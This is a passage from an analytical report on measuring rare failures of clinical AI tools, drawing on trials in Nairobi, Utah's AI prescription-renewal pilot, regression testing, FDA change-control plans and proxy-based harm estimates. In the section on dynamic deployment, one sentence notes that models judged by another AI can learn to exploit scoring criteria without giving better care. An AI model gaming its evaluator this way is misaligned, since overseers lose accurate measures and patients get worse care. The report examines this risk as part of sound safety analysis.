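The errors that Penda reduced were very common, so seven weeks were enough to measure an improvement. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits in the comparison group. The same cycle of changes would give almost no feedback about a failure that occurs once in 5,000 visits.

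### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after that rollout ended, a larger team began a trial at all 16 Penda clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult 2.0 and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned escalation of care and missed diagnoses.

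Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After adjustment, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure is easy to misread because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial appears to rule out a large harm or benefit in these common outcomes, but not a small one.

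Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. The tool did not appear to cause any serious adverse events, but the researchers warn that their trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. A panel judged 42 of 1,000 outputs with red alerts (4.2%) to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The rate for the first version was 7.8%, but the sample and rating scale were different, so the lower rate doesn't show that the tool had become safer.

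The trial offered clinicians no incentives to use the tool. If active deployment was as important as Korom and colleagues believe, the trial tested a weaker intervention, even though the software was much the same. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier rollout, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

The trial report identifies the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although enrolment began in April. The date is probably a mistake for May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, but if it is correct, the model changed during the trial. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At this trial's pace, enrolling them would take more than three years,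 and few developers would leave a language model unchanged for that long.

### What clinicians' complaints can miss

Hyperscribe's developers relied more on written feedback. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments that clinicians submitted between September and December 2025, some of which raised more than one subject. The largest group, 42 comments, was about missing or inadequate entries in the patient's chart, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Another 22 were about the controls, 18 about too much or too little detail, and eight about confusing one speaker with another. Twenty-six were positive.

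Staff investigated the complaints and categorized the results. Some complaints led to new code or prompts, some to a setting for one practice, and some to an explanation for a clinician who had misunderstood the tool. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%.

These percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. They can't be turned into a failure rate because there is no count of uses. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the comments came from early adopters and may overrepresent the most engaged users. A clinician who stopped using Hyperscribe in October would not have complained in December. Engaged users are good at finding awkward buttons and treatment plans that lack detail, but they can report only the errors they notice.

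A change in the mix of complaints is also weak evidence about the worst failures. The developers' list of investigations includes a case in which one patient's information contaminated another's record, with an unclear cause, and a single complaint of that kind should matter more than a dozen about buttons.

The team also tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 stored cases, using scoring criteria that clinicians had written for each case. The first four versions, which included changes to the prompts and to how the software detected instructions, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer language models and had a median score of 95%. The largest measured improvement came from replacing the model, which is also the change that makes evidence about earlier versions hardest to reuse.

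### How much old evidence still counts

Evidence about one version of a tool applies to the next only to the extent that the tool's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a hospital records 3,000 uses without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. But if those uses were split evenly among six versions, the latest has been used only 500 times, and those uses alone give an upper bound of 0.6%.

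A hospital can take a position between these extremes by giving earlier uses partial weight. If the current version has *n* clean uses, earlier versions have *m*, and each earlier use counts as a fraction *w* of a current one, the bound is roughly

3 / (*n* + *w* × *m*)

With *n* = 500 and *m* = 2,500, a weight of one half gives a bound of 0.17%. The weight is a judgement, and a team that wants to expand has a reason to choose a high one. It should be near 1 for a new button colour and near 0 for a new model, unless the team can show that the new model behaves like the old one. Narrowing a tool's scope is usually safer than altering its behaviour. For example, when Utah's prescription pilot removed a drug, the evidence on the remaining drugs could still apply.

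Failures that have been fixed are harder to count. If version 3 caused a serious error and the team corrected it, counting all 3,000 uses as free of serious errors assumes that the correction worked and broke nothing else. AECL made a similar assumption about the Therac-25 after modifying it.

### Retesting on stored and live cases

A regression test runs a new version on stored cases to check that it still handles what the old version handled. In the example above, the team could run the latest version on the 2,500 inputs from earlier versions. Suppose the outputs differ in a medically important way in 50 cases, and reviewers find nothing harmful in them. The latest version then has a clean record on all 3,000 inputs, and the bound returns to 0.1% after only 50 reviews. If nobody reviews those 50 cases, the new version could be failing in all of them, or 2% of the stored inputs.

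Replaying stored cases through the new version is the best available way to reuse old evidence, but it works less well for language models. They seldom produce the same wording twice, so a person or a program has to decide which differences matter, and may miss some. A stored conversation becomes useless once the new chatbot asks a question that the old one didn't, because nobody knows how the patient would have answered. A replay also can't show how clinicians will react to a new screen.

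Regression tests can also be too small to provide much evidence about rare failures. Even if none of Hyperscribe's 823 cases contained a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.36%, and the 736 real cases came from only 168 patients. Developers who test successive versions on the same cases may also end up tuning the software to them. The tests are still well worth running, at about $3,600 in computing costs per version. The greater expense was the 919 hours clinicians spent preparing the scoring criteria.

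A second silent run avoids the problem of familiar cases because it tests the new version on patients the developers have never seen. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates care, requires updates to pass regression tests and then run silently before the software gains more autonomy. If the old version keeps running alongside the new one, reviewers can concentrate on cases where the two disagree, though they will still miss errors that both versions make.

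### Deciding in advance what may change

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future changes to a device when first submitting it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends including a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

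*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a limited number of specific modifications. These must also stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA's December 2024 text allows for changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. It also sensibly guards against gradual change by requiring a company that wants to show its product is equivalent to a device with such a plan to compare it with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

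A small test can miss a rare failure even when the update was authorised in advance. If the plan requires each update to pass 1,000 test cases, a new failure that occurs once in 5,000 uses has only an 18% chance of appearing. The plans also cover only regulated devices. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda could change it without such a plan.

Changes can also come from outside the team. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that model updates, refreshed reference documents and revised policies accumulate after a company has assembled its evidence. It calls for a formal process for deciding which changes require new tests. A hospital that rents a model should therefore ask whether the vendor can replace it without notice.

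According to *Update Opacity* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a change alters the purpose for which a high-risk system was assessed, for example when a tool that supported a decision starts making it automatically. This is a good rule for staged rollouts, which often reduce human review without changing the software.

### Dynamic deployment

Rosenthal and colleagues propose continuing to train a tool while hospitals use it, an approach they call dynamic deployment. A trial would test both the tool and the process for updating it. The updates could draw on patient outcomes, expert reviews or user feedback, and could change anything from the model's parameters to staff training.

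One advantage of the proposal is that it allows for changes in users' behavior. At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult began making fewer mistakes even before the first alert. Another advantage is that a trial can compare a changing system with ordinary care, which can test whether patients do better when a hospital adopts a tool and keeps improving it. Penda's rollout did something similar, since the team kept altering the tool during induction while half the clinicians worked without it.

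Rosenthal and colleagues cite adaptive drug trials as a precedent, because for more than 30 years these trials have used incoming results to change how patients are assigned to treatments. The comparison is limited because in most such trials the treatments themselves stay the same, so early results still describe the drug that later patients receive. In a dynamic deployment the treatment changes too, and the average result may not describe the version in use at the end. This is a serious problem for rare failures. If a tool had 500 uses a week and a substantial update every Monday, evidence from its current version alone could never bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 0.6%.

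Choosing the updates is also difficult. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers systems in which one AI model judges another's output and the scores determine what changes. It argues that independent clinical evidence should decide whether such a change reaches patients. One concern is that models can learn to exploit the scoring criteria without giving better care, although the paper acknowledges that the evidence for this comes mainly from preprints.

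Feedback from patients can mislead in the same way. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients felt their needs had been met when they got medicine, whether or not they needed it. A system that learned from this signal might start to recommend unnecessary drugs.

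Some researchers hope that the FDA's plans will accommodate AI agents that keep changing after release. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes the plans as central to regulating these agents. But the plans require a manufacturer to specify changes in advance, which is difficult if the system is meant to discover them. Rosenthal and colleagues also concede that outcome data are hard to collect, that many vendors don't let hospitals modify their models, and that predictable tasks such as reading images would benefit less.

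A hospital can get much of the benefit of frequent updates by allowing them while clinicians still check every output, then freezing the tool before deciding whether to reduce that review. At 500 checked uses a week, six weeks without a failure would lower the 95% upper bound on the frozen version's failure rate to 0.1%.

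## A worked case: Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah and Doctronic, an American company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, have agreed on a schedule for withdrawing physician review from an AI tool that renews prescriptions. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic applied to Utah's "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which the state can temporarily relax its own rules for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed it in October 2025. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for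 AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

### How a renewal works

A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo, then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network with records of the prescriptions people have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case, which means sending it to a physician to decide. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at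 any point, and pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system.

The contract limits the tool to a list of 192 drugs. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Many of the listed drugs are fairly harmless, such as vitamin E, antihistamines and stool softeners. But the original list also included blood thinners such as apixaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients.

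Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders are among the study's authors. Treating an urgent complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Instead of a silent trial, the contract provides for a first live phase in which a physician reviews the AI's decisions before they reach the patient.

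### Three phases and a gate that moved

Each phase in the contract gives physicians less control than the one before. The last two columns of the table apply the arithmetic from earlier in this report, on the generous assumptions that each patient counts as one independent use and that reviewers notice every serious error.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Upper bound on the error rate if reviewers find none | Chance of having caught a 1-in-1,000 error |
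|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% | 22% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% (all 1,250 patients) | 71% (all 1,250 patients) |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Depends on the number of renewals | 95% after 30,000 renewals in this phase, at 10% review |

If reviewers check 5% of renewals instead of 10%, the number needed in the last row doubles from 30,000 to 60,000. If they notice only a third of serious errors, as physicians did when checking AI-drafted replies in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, the bound after phase two is 0.72%, and phase three needs 90,000 renewals at 10% review.

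The evidence about individual drugs is much weaker. There are 250 patients and 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Requests will cluster on a few common drugs, so many of the others may not come up at all. If flecainide made up one request in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that nobody in phase one asked for it.

Pharmacists might also catch errors, since they can question any renewal, and the contract requires a second AI model to check every conversation. If that model were good at spotting dangerous renewals, phase three would need far fewer than 30,000 renewals. But the contract gives no detection rate for it, and language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

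The contract also sets no numerical pass marks for its benchmarks. The phase one benchmarks include how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. An agreement rate of 70% would not fail any benchmark as written, though the office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. No benchmark measures harm to patients. Doctronic must separately report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", which is a weaker duty than contacting patients to find out.

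Published accounts of the phases disagree. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), dated a week after the launch, describes physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed contract instead set a single threshold of 250 patients in total. The state later adopted a rule very close to the one the firm described. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

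The new rule improves on the old one. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if these are the groups, phase one now needs at least 2,250 prescriptions. The five drugs in the class for blood thinners and antiplatelet drugs would average 50 prescriptions each before the class could advance. Classes that few patients use would also stay under full review for longer. But the upper bound for any one class is still 1.2%, and the rule now counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle has said many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may provide much less information than 250 patients.

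For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, but the contract requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The state's list of contract changes does not mention a reduction. If the 10% figure were right, physicians would have checked about 350 patients by the end of phase two instead of 1,250, and the best possible upper bound would be about 0.9%.

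### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, after which at least one physician had approved 97% of the renewal recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

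The percentages came without a count of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there had been 250 cases, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, the first physician would have questioned 16, and about five would have had neither physician's approval. Five in 180 is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 6%.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may well have been conscientious, but the company can't reach phase two unless they mostly agree with its product. The state has begun an independent evaluation, but its results are not yet public.

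The 97% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. Second opinions could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this because they include second opinions only on the disputed cases, and the two physicians disagreed in about two thirds of those.

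A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record can leave out, including new kidney disease, recent laboratory values and a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still active. If the patient doesn't mention one of these and the chatbot's questions don't bring it out, the physician won't know about it, and the physician and the AI can both approve a renewal that should have been refused. A high agreement rate is good evidence that the AI reasons like a physician who has the same information, but it can't show whether that information was adequate.

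The latest published results on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, date from about three months after launch. By then, the office said, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to it. Doctronic had rated every disagreement between the AI and a physician as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These results are only mildly reassuring, because a physician had approved every prescription.

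The early figures also allow a rough forecast for phase two. If its 1,000 patients resemble the first ones and make one request each, the AI will renew about 720 prescriptions. In about 65 of these, the first physician would have wanted more information, and in about 20 neither physician would have approved. These patients will get their prescriptions before a physician checks them. Most would probably come to no harm, since repeating a blood pressure pill for a month without a recent test is seldom dangerous. The speed of these checks matters a great deal, but the contract sets no deadline for them.

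Doctronic may also change the tool. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where physicians found it too cautious. If the AI had renewed all of those cases, which make up nearly 9% of the total, its renewal rate would have risen from 72% to about 81%, and the additional patients would be those with something unusual in their cases. The evidence from phase one would not cover the AI's behaviour after such a change. The office sensibly says that overcaution is welcome in a new system and that it is not rushing to reduce it.

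### What the state changed

Utah has removed two drugs from the list, flecainide and butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills), which leaves 190. The slides mention one of the removals, and the office's later list of changes includes both.

Flecainide's removal did not depend on anyone observing a failure. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list, and the office consulted clinical experts and proposed the change in its May memorandum. A pilot of this size could easily have ended without a single flecainide request. Specialists found the problem by reading the list, and they could have done so before launch. The office had asked several Utah clinicians to review the list before launch, and it removed some other drugs on their advice.

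The memorandum proposed tighter rules for other risky drugs. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned operations, and a "yes" to any of these would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. Patients would see a physician at about day 90 and have a review twice a year, with current laboratory values on file. The AI would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids on its own, and patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

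These are good rules, but they are hard to reconcile with another part of the memorandum, which says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office uses that exclusion to argue that access to full medical records would improve safety only modestly. The argument is weaker if some of the listed drugs do need laboratory values. It is also unclear whether the rules are binding, because the office's list of contract changes includes only the removal of the two drugs and the new gate for phase two. The slides mention a "clarification of process on certain drugs" without details.

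The office considered requiring Doctronic to either retrieve each patient's medical record or give the patient a free video visit, but decided against it. It expected little extra safety because the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most, and it judged that several other renewal services work with about as little information. It also wanted the evidence that the pilot could produce, and it warned in its memorandum that a strict rule could restrict access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record the reasons when patients decline. It conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

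The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Its current policy bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure against it or cover the cost themselves.

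### The dispute

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

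The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. The reply is a fair answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but it does much less to address the later phases, which were the reason for having a pilot.

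The two sides also compare the AI with different things. The board compares it with a renewal as it should be, in which a physician reassesses the patient, while the office's memorandum describes what often happens, in which a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. If the real alternative is a hurried approval, or no medicine because the patient couldn't get an appointment, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be safer even if it makes a few errors. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. But the pilot has no comparison group, nobody yet knows how many of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone without medicine,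 and the office acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefit.

Other critics have focused on oversight. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the programme. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told him that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman wants AI prescribing systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though he does not oppose their use. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to autonomous refills altogether and called on federal regulators to act.

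Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a more measured view in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. Stanford's summary credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the review of the first 250 patients. TechTarget reports that Mello worried mainly that the contract left Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear and that the tool's scope might expand once people had accepted it. The state's later changes to the liability terms respond to the first concern. The second looks well founded, since Pavelle has already told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. The state's slides list Mello among its healthcare AI advisers, along with several clinicians, which suggests that the state is listening to at least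 some of its critics.

### Where the pilots stand in December 2026

Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year, and the office's current guidance allows two extensions. In late November, the office still said in its public answers that any continuation was its decision, but it reported neither a decision nor a move to phase two there. When Perrone wrote in July, physicians were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon.

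Utah has meanwhile expanded the programme. Legion Health has a second renewal pilot, and in October the state added three other pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had started by October 8. Nolla Health's pilot had, and it goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can diagnose acne and prescribe a new treatment. At the time of the slides, the office was asking the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

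ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The first stage has less than half as many patients as Doctronic's, and the second has half as many. If there were no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 3% after the first stage and 0.5% after the second. The smaller numbers are easier to justify because Nolla can prescribe only creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne, and a wrong acne prescription is much less likely to kill anyone than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

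The newer pilots have firmer criteria for advancing. The office's published answers describe two independent physicians approving every prescription in the first stage. To advance, a company needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires the AI to refuse or escalate. The answers also give a slower review schedule than ASCO AI in Oncology does, weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and automatically returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's contract contains no such stopping rule. Doctronic's early results would fail the 95% threshold if only the first reviewer's agreement counted (91%) but pass it on the combined rate (97%), so a numerical threshold also has to specify whose agreement counts.

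The office also now plans to send new proposals to third-party evaluators before approving them, and independent firms and academic health organisations are due to examine decision logs from the acne and pelvic floor pilots. How federal law applies is less clear. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive only state rules. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all.

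## Learning about rare failures from near misses and simulated cases

Physicians in Utah's pilot wanted more information about 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, while the state's last report mentioned no serious safety incidents. Utah can therefore learn very little from counting incidents. It can learn more from the questioned renewals, because some of them show how a patient could get the wrong drug. These renewals are a proxy signal, which is a more frequent event, such as a near miss or a corrected error, that people use to learn about a rarer harm.

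### Multiplying from errors to injuries

To use proxy signals, reviewers record every error, including the ones they caught, and grade each by the harm it could plausibly have caused. A misspelt street name and a missing allergy are both errors in a clinical note, but only the missing allergy could kill someone. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, propose a scheme of this kind for AI-written summaries of consultations. With graded errors, a hospital can estimate

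harm rate = error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × chance that an uncaught error injures the patient

Suppose a tool makes a potentially serious error in 2% of uses, reviewers miss 5% of those errors, and 10% of the missed errors injure someone. The harm rate is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 uses. A hospital would need about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. But each of the three rates is large enough to estimate from a few hundred observations.

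| Factor | Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10 errors in 500 uses | 2% | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Chance that nobody catches the error | Reviewers miss 5 of 100 planted errors | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| Chance that an uncaught error injures | A panel judges that 10 of 100 errors would have injured someone | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

The harm rate is the product of three uncertain estimates. It would be about 1 in 1,400 if all three were at the top of their intervals and about 1 in 130,000 if all three were at the bottom. Independent estimates are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction, and combining their uncertainties properly gives a range from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 3,000. This is far more informative than the 500 uses alone, which, without an injury, would only put the rate below 1 in 167. About half of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating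 the reviewers' miss rate from five missed errors, so planting more errors would reduce it more than extending the pilot would.

A bigger problem is that the factors may be related. The last factor should be the chance that an *uncaught* error injures someone, but a panel usually grades all the errors, most of which were caught. Suppose that out of 1,000 errors, 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Reviewers miss 2% of the obvious errors and 32% of the subtle ones, or 50 errors (5%) in all. If uncaught, obvious errors would injure 5% of patients and subtle ones 55%, for an average of 10%. These averages match those in the table, so the formula predicts five injuries. The true number is between 18 and 19, because most of the errors that reviewers miss are subtle ones, which are more likely to injure someone. The harm rate is then about 1 in 2,700 uses instead of 1 in 10,000.

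The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A tenfold overdose is dangerous but conspicuous, so a pharmacist may catch it more often than a trivial error. A hospital could check for this by grading the severity of only the errors that the first reviewer missed, but these are scarce. If they occur once per 1,000 uses, finding 20 would take about 20,000 uses, and a second reviewer would have to check every one. Planting errors of known severity takes much less work and shows whether reviewers miss the dangerous ones more often.

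The trial of AI Consult in Nairobi shows how much an estimate of uncaught errors can depend on what counts as one. Experts who reviewed red-alert outputs for Agweyu and colleagues rated 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the tool's advice fully in 19.5% of the reviewed encounters and partly in another 57.3%. If they followed unsafe advice as often as any other advice, they followed it fully in about 0.8% of these encounters, or at least partly in about 3.2%. Checking whether each unsafe output reached the patient's notes would be better than relying on this assumption. For the tool's first version, 58% of harmful recommendations had ended up in the notes.

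The chance of injury is usually the weakest of the three estimates. Nobody can ethically leave errors uncorrected to see how many patients they hurt, so the figure tends to come from expert opinion.

### Bile duct injury in gallbladder surgery

In gallbladder surgery, researchers have to rely on a proxy because the injury they want to prevent, a cut to the main bile duct, is too rare for any pilot to measure. Surgeons usually remove the gallbladder through small incisions while watching a video feed, and AI software can label the anatomy on the screen. A cut to the duct can cause sepsis, repeated operations and sometimes death. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that major injuries occur in about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. At a rate of 0.3%, a pilot of 300 operations would have about one injury on average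 even without the software. Showing that the software had halved the rate would take about 15,700 operations in each group.

Researchers therefore test whether the software recognises the anatomy. This proxy is well-reasoned, because a visual illusion was the primary cause of 97% of the 252 bile duct injuries in an analysis that the review cites. Typically the surgeon mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct, the short branch to the gallbladder that the operation is supposed to cut. Other software checks for the "critical view of safety", in which the surgeon has cleared away enough tissue to confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder.

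Even so, none of the studies in the review showed fewer injuries. Of the 39 that directly developed or evaluated such software, 24 had not gone beyond offline or internal tests, and six had shown that the software could run in a live operating room. One study followed the software after deployment but measured how surgeons worked rather than patient outcomes.

Injury rates could stay the same even if the software scores well on recognition. Difficult operations are underrepresented in the data, even though they involve the inflammation and bleeding that distort the view. Suppose the software identifies the ducts correctly in 98% of ordinary operations and 70% of badly inflamed ones. If only 5% of the test videos show inflamed cases, its overall score is still 96.6%. Human assessors also disagree about whether a surgeon has achieved the critical view, so the training labels are uncertain.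 The worst possibility is that the illusion that misleads the surgeon also causes the software to label the main duct as the one to cut.

A proxy can improve while patients do worse, as a well-known cardiology trial showed. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and flecainide, one of the drugs that Utah took off its list, suppresses them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, compared flecainide and a similar drug with placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Sixty-three of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

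### Reviewing the riskiest cases, then weighting back

A hospital with limited reviewer time can deliberately review more of the cases it considers risky. It then has to correct for the lopsided sample. The estimator is

estimated failure rate = Σ Wₕ × (xₕ / nₕ)

where Wₕ is the share of all uses that fall in group *h*, nₕ is the number of uses reviewed in that group, and xₕ is the number of failures among them. Within each group, reviewers must pick cases at random.

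Suppose a tool has 20,000 uses, of which 1,000 involve high-risk drugs, and reviewers have time to read 600.

| Group | Share of uses | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate in sample | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk drugs | 5% | 400 | 16 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 95% | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The overall estimate is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Dividing 16 failures by 600 reviews would give 2.7%, which is more than 13 times too high.

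The reviewers now have 16 failures to study, whereas a random sample of 600 would probably have included only one or two. But the targeted sample gives a poor upper bound on the overall failure rate. Although the reviewers found no failures in 200 ordinary uses, the rate in that group could still be as high as 1.5%, which would make the overall rate about 1.6%. A random sample of 600 with one failure would give an upper bound of about 0.8%. Each ordinary use in the targeted sample represents 95 others, so a single failure among them would have more than tripled the estimated overall rate. Reviewing 200 high-risk uses and 400 ordinary ones instead would lower the upper bound to about 0.9% and still turn up around eight failures. That split is a better use of the reviewers' time unless the hospital only wants examples to learn from.

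Published studies often use targeted samples too. Normand (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, selected 277 patients from about 2.1 million records and described the failures in 45 detailed vignettes. These vignettes help explain why a tool fails, but the failure rate in a targeted sample isn't the rate a clinic should expect. Similarly, the 4.2% rate of unsafe outputs in Nairobi covers only red alerts, not cases where the tool showed a green tick but should have raised an alarm.

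### NOHARM

Researchers can write as many simulated cases of rare situations as they like, without waiting for real ones to occur. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describe NOHARM, a prominent set of cases they built from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians reviewed a random sample of the questions and picked 149 candidates. They altered details to protect patients' identities, and specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's history, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

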